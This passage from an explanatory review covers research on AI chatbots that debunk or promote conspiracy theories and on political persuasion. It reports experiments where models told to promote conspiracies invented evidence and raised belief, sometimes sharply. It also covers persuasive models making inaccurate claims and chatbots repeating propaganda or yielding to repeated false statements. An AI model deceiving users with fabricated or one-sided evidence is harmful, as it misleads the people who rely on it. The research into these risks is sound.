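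Independent researchers found a sharper limit of this kind with a chatbot that offered no facts. *Using an AI-powered "street epistemologist" chatbot and reflection tasks to diminish conspiracy theory beliefs*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, tested a chatbot based on street epistemology, in which one person asks another how they came to a belief and whether that is a reliable way to find out what is true. The chatbot asked people for their reasons for the belief and then their reservations about it. Other participants wrote about either their reasons or their reservations, without a chatbot.

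All three exercises weakened belief, and the differences between them were not significant. Writing about reservations weakened ordinary beliefs, such as the belief that spicy food is good for the metabolism, about as much as it weakened conspiracy beliefs. But the beliefs of the most conspiratorially minded participants did not change, and some results suggested that reflection might strengthen them.

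The study included only people who rated their belief in a theory from 6 to 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, because the researchers wanted believers with some doubt. It therefore did not test people who were completely certain. Its main results are before-and-after changes, which may include some regression to the mean.

Reflection is unlikely to explain the debunking effect, since the control groups in 2024 also wrote out their reasons for believing. But the reflection study suggests a cheaper intervention for people with some doubts, and one that can't spread false facts, though it seems to weaken beliefs whether or not they are true.

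### Independent replications and the wider record

Direct replications by people outside the original team would be more valuable than further extensions by its members. Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had run two such experiments at Dartmouth College, but he gave no sample size, model or effect size. His statement therefore supports the claim that the effect exists but can't be used to estimate its size.

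*Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes the meta-analysis behind the average effect of 0.16, which the psychologist Lukasz Stasielowicz of the University of Salzburg based on 56 samples, mostly from Western countries. Checking a theory's specific claims worked better than ridicule or general lessons in scepticism, and offering an alternative explanation helped. Effects were also larger when the arguments addressed the exact belief that the researchers measured. A debunking dialogue does all three, so its success is consistent with these findings.

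The Trump and Kirk experiments allow a fairer comparison than that average does, because the fact list resembles a conventional intervention and was read by the same kind of people who had the dialogue. The list reduced belief by only about 1 point more than a chat about cats and dogs, while the debunking dialogue reduced it by about 7. In *Just the Facts*, a single message tailored to the participant kept most of the effect of a full dialogue. These results suggest that tailoring matters more than conversation, although the list only gave facts about the event and did not argue against anyone's theory.

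Stasielowicz's main cautions apply to the chatbot studies too. Participants in debunking experiments can usually guess the study's purpose, and only a handful of the experiments have used chatbots. Some other kinds of intervention appeared to strengthen conspiracy beliefs. There is also little evidence from outside the United States. Ballot and colleagues recruited partly in Britain, but the other chatbot experiments with known samples were mostly or entirely American, and Rabb and colleagues call for tests elsewhere.

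### Who can be reached outside a survey

Paid participants are a favourable audience. *Just the Facts* screened out people who failed attention checks, wrote careless answers or took the survey on a phone. The rest had agreed to a task before they knew they would be arguing with an AI, and even the group told of the AI's aim learned of it only after starting the survey. These results therefore don't show who would start such a conversation without being paid.

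Some participants dropped out even though they were paid. In the Trump experiment, 32 people left the debunking group and 3 left the group that chatted about pets, which was half the size. In the Kirk experiment, the two groups had similar dropout rates. The people who dropped out had similar starting beliefs to those who stayed, and in the Trump experiment they trusted AI slightly more, so it isn't obvious that the debunking drove away the most suspicious people.

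Visitors to the public website, DebunkBot, come by choice. Dollman counted more than 30,000 in its first months, but the great majority never finished a conversation, and about a third of those who did withheld their data. He regrets that the people suspicious enough to refuse are those researchers would most want to study. Of the users who gave their politics, 68% leaned Democratic and 11.5% Republican, and more had a doctorate than had only a high school diploma. The most common pattern was to rate belief at 100 both before and after the conversation, though only 9% of users did so. In his lecture slides *Debunking Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories Using Human-AI Dialogues*, Rand later put the number of visitors above 100,000 and said that the site replicates the effect, though it has no control group.

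Rand told The Wall Street Journal that his team had also built bots that fact-check posts on the social network Bluesky when someone tags them, with versions for X and Facebook to follow. Other readers can see the replies, so a bot might influence people who would never open a debunking website. This intervention differs from the one in the experiments because the reply is public, the poster may not have asked for it, and they have an audience in front of whom to defend their view.

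An AI's tone may affect people's willingness to talk to it more than its ability to persuade them. Rand told the newspaper about unpublished experiments in which a condescending AI was somewhat less persuasive than a neutral one. When participants thought they were talking to an expert, condescension did not reduce the persuasive effect, but it made people less interested in talking. Rabb and colleagues warn that believers may think a debunking chatbot is part of the conspiracy. They suggest being open about the bot's instructions, but have not tested whether that would persuade people who distrust the bot to use it.

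None of these experiments sought out activists whose friendships, reputation or income depend on a theory. Such people may be rare, but they produce much of the material that others come to believe. An experiment could offer the conversation to members of conspiracy groups and include everyone invited in the results, even those who refuse.

The longest follow-ups were at two months, in the first 2024 experiment and in the study done after the assassination attempt on Trump. Only the 2024 experiment measured the original belief again. None of these studies tested whether the change lasts a year, or whether it survives a return to the websites and friends that made the theory convincing.

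## Whether this is beneficial persuasion

In the experiments described so far, the AI argued against theories that are nearly all false, so any success made people's beliefs more accurate. This doesn't show that AI persuasion improves beliefs in general, but there is an argument that it does. AI persuades mostly by offering evidence, and that evidence is mostly accurate. People respond to the quality of evidence, and true claims usually have better evidence than false ones. Persuasive AI should therefore make beliefs more accurate on average, whoever uses it.

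Costello and colleagues (2024) wrote that people are generally willing to update their beliefs when they see compelling evidence, and that AI could supply accurate information on a large scale, for example in response to internet searches about conspiracy theories. In *Generative AI as a tool for truth*, a commentary in the same issue of Science, Bonnefon and Bago (2024) welcomed the result as evidence that a technology often criticised for spreading misinformation can also do good.

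Costello and colleagues warned that a model without proper safeguards could also talk people into false beliefs, and that lies might make more compelling arguments than facts. They called it a key open question whether AI is as persuasive when arguing for false claims as for true ones.

The premise that evidence persuaded the participants has good support, since most of the effect disappeared when facts and arguments were removed from the conversations. The other premises are harder to establish.

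### Accuracy and true conspiracies in the 2024 study

Costello and colleagues hired a professional fact-checker to assess all 128 claims that GPT-4 Turbo made in a set of typical conversations covering the 11 main types of conspiracy theory. The fact-checker rated 127 claims true, one misleading and none false, and found no political bias.

If the 128 claims were a random sample of everything the AI wrote, its false-claim rate would probably be no higher than 2% or 3%. But they came from a few conversations with one model, mostly about theories people have been rebutting for years. An AI may do worse on recent events, as when Gemini 2.5 Pro denied that Charlie Kirk had been murdered. Checking claims one at a time also can't show whether the AI left out facts that supported the participant's side.

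If people respond to the quality of evidence, a debunking dialogue should fail against a theory that is true. About 1.2% of participants, or roughly 25 people, named a true one, such as MKUltra, the CIA's secret mind-control experiments of the 1950s and 1960s. The dialogue raised their belief by an estimated 6.5 points relative to the control group, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 52. A fall of 39 points would be more than twice the main effect in either 2024 experiment, and a rise of 52 would be a very large backfire. Although the estimate does not differ significantly from zero, the interval is too wide to show that the dialogue failed against true theories.

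Costello and colleagues also reported that the effect on true theories differed from the effect on the others by 20.6 points, with an interval from 8 to 33. This interval is only about a quarter as wide as the one for the smaller group, although a difference between two groups is normally at least as uncertain as the estimate for the smaller one. The two analyses presumably made different assumptions about how much people's responses vary, and those assumptions matter a lot with so few people.

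Even a precise result would be hard to interpret. The AI was instructed to argue against whatever theory a participant named. If belief in MKUltra did not fall, participants may have recognised that the AI's arguments were weak, or the AI may have confirmed that the programme was real. Only the first explanation would show that people are sensitive to truth.

Costello and colleagues do not restate either result in their corrected record. The correction should hardly affect the fact-check of the AI's claims, but adding or removing a few people could easily change the result based on 25 participants.

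### AI that argues for conspiracy theories

A more direct test is to have an AI argue for false claims and see whether it is less persuasive. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), again including Pennycook and Rand, ran four such experiments with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers kept only people whose belief was between 25 and 75 on the usual scale. The AI argued against the theory with half of the participants and for it with the other half, which the researchers call "bunking". In every experiment except the third, the AI was allowed to invent evidence for either side.

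The table gives the average changes in belief, in points. The last column gives the share of the AI's supporting claims that an automated fact-check scored as false when the AI was promoting a theory. The table leaves out GPT-5.2, which mostly would not promote the theories.

| Model | Rise after a promoting dialogue | Fall after a debunking dialogue | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
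| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

When the AI was allowed to lie, it raised belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it reduced belief, and the two effects did not differ significantly in size in the first two experiments. Removing GPT-4o's safeguards made little difference, because the standard version already tried to promote the theory in 97% of the conversations where it was told to. None of the experiments had a control conversation, but control groups in earlier studies barely changed their minds, and choosing participants from the middle of the belief scale leaves little room for regression to the mean.

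One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails", chemicals supposedly released from aircraft, to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied made-up evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. This is an extreme example of how much a single conversation can change someone's beliefs.

People did not seem to notice anything wrong. In the first experiment, they rated the promoting AI's arguments as stronger than the debunking AI's and its information as newer to them, and considered it no more biased. Their trust in AI also rose more after talking to the promoting AI. However, that AI had the advantage of agreeing with a theory they already found partly credible. The paper is inconsistent about these ratings, since a pooled analysis of all four experiments favours the debunking AI.

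People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in whichever direction the AI argued, so their trust did not help them tell good evidence from bad. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes a related Penn State study in which people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when its information was badly wrong.

The promotion experiments are strong evidence that people respond to how good evidence looks rather than to its actual quality, which they can rarely check during a short conversation. The experiments don't show that an AI could turn convinced sceptics into believers, because they included no convinced sceptics.

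### Advantages that truth did have

Debunking produced more very large changes in belief. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points in the AI's direction after a debunking dialogue, compared with 7% after a promoting one. Promoting persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it. Debunking persuaded fewer people, but they gave up their theories more completely.

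The false beliefs were also easy to correct. After each promoting dialogue, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used false information, and a second AI rebutted its false claims. In the first experiment this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who worried about chemtrails ended at 10%. But the correction came immediately, with a warning, from an AI that had the full transcript of the first conversation. Someone misled outside the study would get none of this. And because the researchers corrected everyone, as ethics required, nobody knows how long the false beliefs would have lasted.

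Truth had its clearest advantage in what people were willing to share. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they were to share it. After a debunking dialogue, the share of people likely to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share likely to post against it rose by 22.2. After dialogues promoting the theory, the share likely to post in support rose by less than 9 points with Claude or Grok and by about 4 with Gemini, and none of these increases was statistically significant. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than what they believe privately, since sharing something false can damage their reputation. But the experiment measured only intentions to share mock posts, and the people who spread conspiracy theories most may worry less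 about their reputations.

### Restricting the AI to true statements

In the third experiment, the researchers added a truth constraint, an instruction that GPT-4o must use only accurate and truthful arguments. The effect of promoting a conspiracy theory fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while debunking remained about as effective. The constraint worked partly because the AI did not argue for the theory in about 15% of the promoting dialogues. In many of these it argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by an average of 14.4 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was about 64% as large as the standard model's.

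The researchers recruited the people in this experiment separately from those who had talked to the unconstrained model, so the comparison is not randomised. The people in this experiment were also about 11 years younger on average. But the debunking effect was similar in both groups, which suggests that they were about equally easy to persuade.

GPT-5.2 already behaved as if it had such a constraint. When the researchers told it to promote a theory and allowed it to invent evidence, it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in about 16%. Belief fell by 14 points on average among the people it was supposed to convince. This shows that developers can build a capable model that resists this use. But Claude, Gemini and Grok tried to promote the theory in 88% to 97% of conversations, and a propagandist can choose which model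 to use.

A truth constraint can't remove the problem completely, because true statements can mislead. An AI arguing that the US government staged the 9/11 attacks could truthfully say that in 1962 American military leaders proposed staging attacks and blaming them on Cuba, a plan called Operation Northwoods. If it leaves out that the Kennedy administration rejected the plan, every sentence in the argument could pass a fact-check, and a reader may still think the government has a record of staging attacks.

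In all of the first three experiments, Costello and colleagues found signs that AI can mislead people with accurate claims. Even in the quarter of conspiracy-promoting dialogues with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points. This also limits what the 2024 fact-check can establish, since 127 true claims could in principle add up to a one-sided case.

### Political persuasion

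Most political questions have no well-documented right answer, so they are a useful test of what happens when the truth limits an AI less. In the largest study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers varied the models, their training and their instructions to find out what made them persuasive.

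Facts mattered in this study too. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. They also did better than models told to use storytelling or appeal to people's moral values. The number of checkable claims explained about 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the versions the researchers tested. The newer work on conspiracy theories found no such link, but it compared individual conversations rather than versions.

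The claims were mostly accurate, with 81% rated more accurate than not, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an effect of 15.9 points, with 30% of claims inaccurate.

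The inaccuracy seems to be a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. An AI pushed to make as many factual claims as possible may run out of accurate ones. This is less worrying than if false claims were the most persuasive, but it is still a reason not to assume that persuasive AI will be accurate. Someone who trains an AI only to persuade may spread falsehoods without meaning to.

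*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study by Lin and colleagues in which more than 2,300 Americans talked with an AI that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. The conversations moved support by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, which is much smaller than the effects on conspiracy beliefs but larger than the average effect of a political advertisement. About a third of the shift remained a month later. Supplying facts was again among the best predictors of persuasion.

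The researchers had told the AI to stick to the facts, and most of its claims were accurate. But in the United States, Canada and Poland, AI supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than AI supporting left-leaning ones. Voters on different sides can therefore get information of different quality from AI given the same instruction to be truthful, and they have no easy way to tell.

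### Who decides what the AI argues for

Vargiu and Nai ask who controls this persuasive ability. They call for limits on political outreach and for rules requiring companies to disclose what they train their models to do and to tell users when they are talking to an AI. They are concerned with elections, but the question also applies to conspiracy theories. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 Turbo classified participants' beliefs as conspiracy theories or not, and the researchers decided that the AI should argue against every belief classified as one. Most people would accept that decision for claims that the Moon landings were faked, but it is harder to accept for the theory that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, which was among the topics in the promotion experiments and which some US intelligence agencies consider likely.

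One reply is that a debunking dialogue respects people's judgement, because participants chose the theory themselves, gave their reasons, and were free to reject the AI's. This is a fair defence of an AI that presents the evidence honestly, but it doesn't justify an AI that makes the best case for a conclusion someone else has chosen, even though participants in the promotion experiments were just as free to disagree.

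Another objection is that participants in 2024 knew they were talking to an AI but not that it had instructions to change their minds. This objection is easier to answer, because a later experiment announced the AI's aim and the effect did not clearly weaken. According to Nature Asia, participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. Anyone who wants to use AI against conspiracy theories can therefore disclose that aim without losing much of the effect. Costello and colleagues suggested publishing the AI's instructions and labelling its sources.

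Partisan persuaders have more reason to hide what they are doing. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was less persuasive in arguing against economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. That is a reason to make disclosure compulsory, but disclosure does not settle who should choose the topics, particularly for search summaries and social media bots that address people who never asked for an argument.

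### Chatbots that nobody told to debunk

Most people who ask an AI about a conspiracy theory use an ordinary chatbot, with no researcher telling it what to argue. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six popular chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. For each story, they asked a neutral question and a leading one, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

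The chatbots debunked the stories about three quarters of the time, and all of them rejected the premise about the monastery. They left false stories unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories they covered. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context. NPR had counted mixed answers as failures, including one in which Meta AI presented a false story as a magazine's reporting and expressed doubt only in the sixth paragraph.

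Other tests are less reassuring. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several chatbots repeated false claims circulating online, even after the charity had published articles correcting them. The answer can also depend on the model and the language. When asked in English how many Taiwanese had signed a petition against their president, ChatGPT warned that the figures seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked in Mandarin, the Chinese model DeepSeek cited Russian state media for the claim that more than a third of the population had signed.

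Chatbots have not become steadily more reliable, either. NewsGuard found that they repeated false information twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier, as Axios reported in *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025). Over that year, developers gave chatbots access to the web and made them less likely to decline a question, which made them more useful but also exposed them to more bad sources.

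A committed believer is also unlikely to accept the first answer. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test in which researchers repeated the same false statement to seven models throughout a conversation. The models agreed with it in 0.08% to 12.3% of their responses, and some alternated between accepting and rejecting it.
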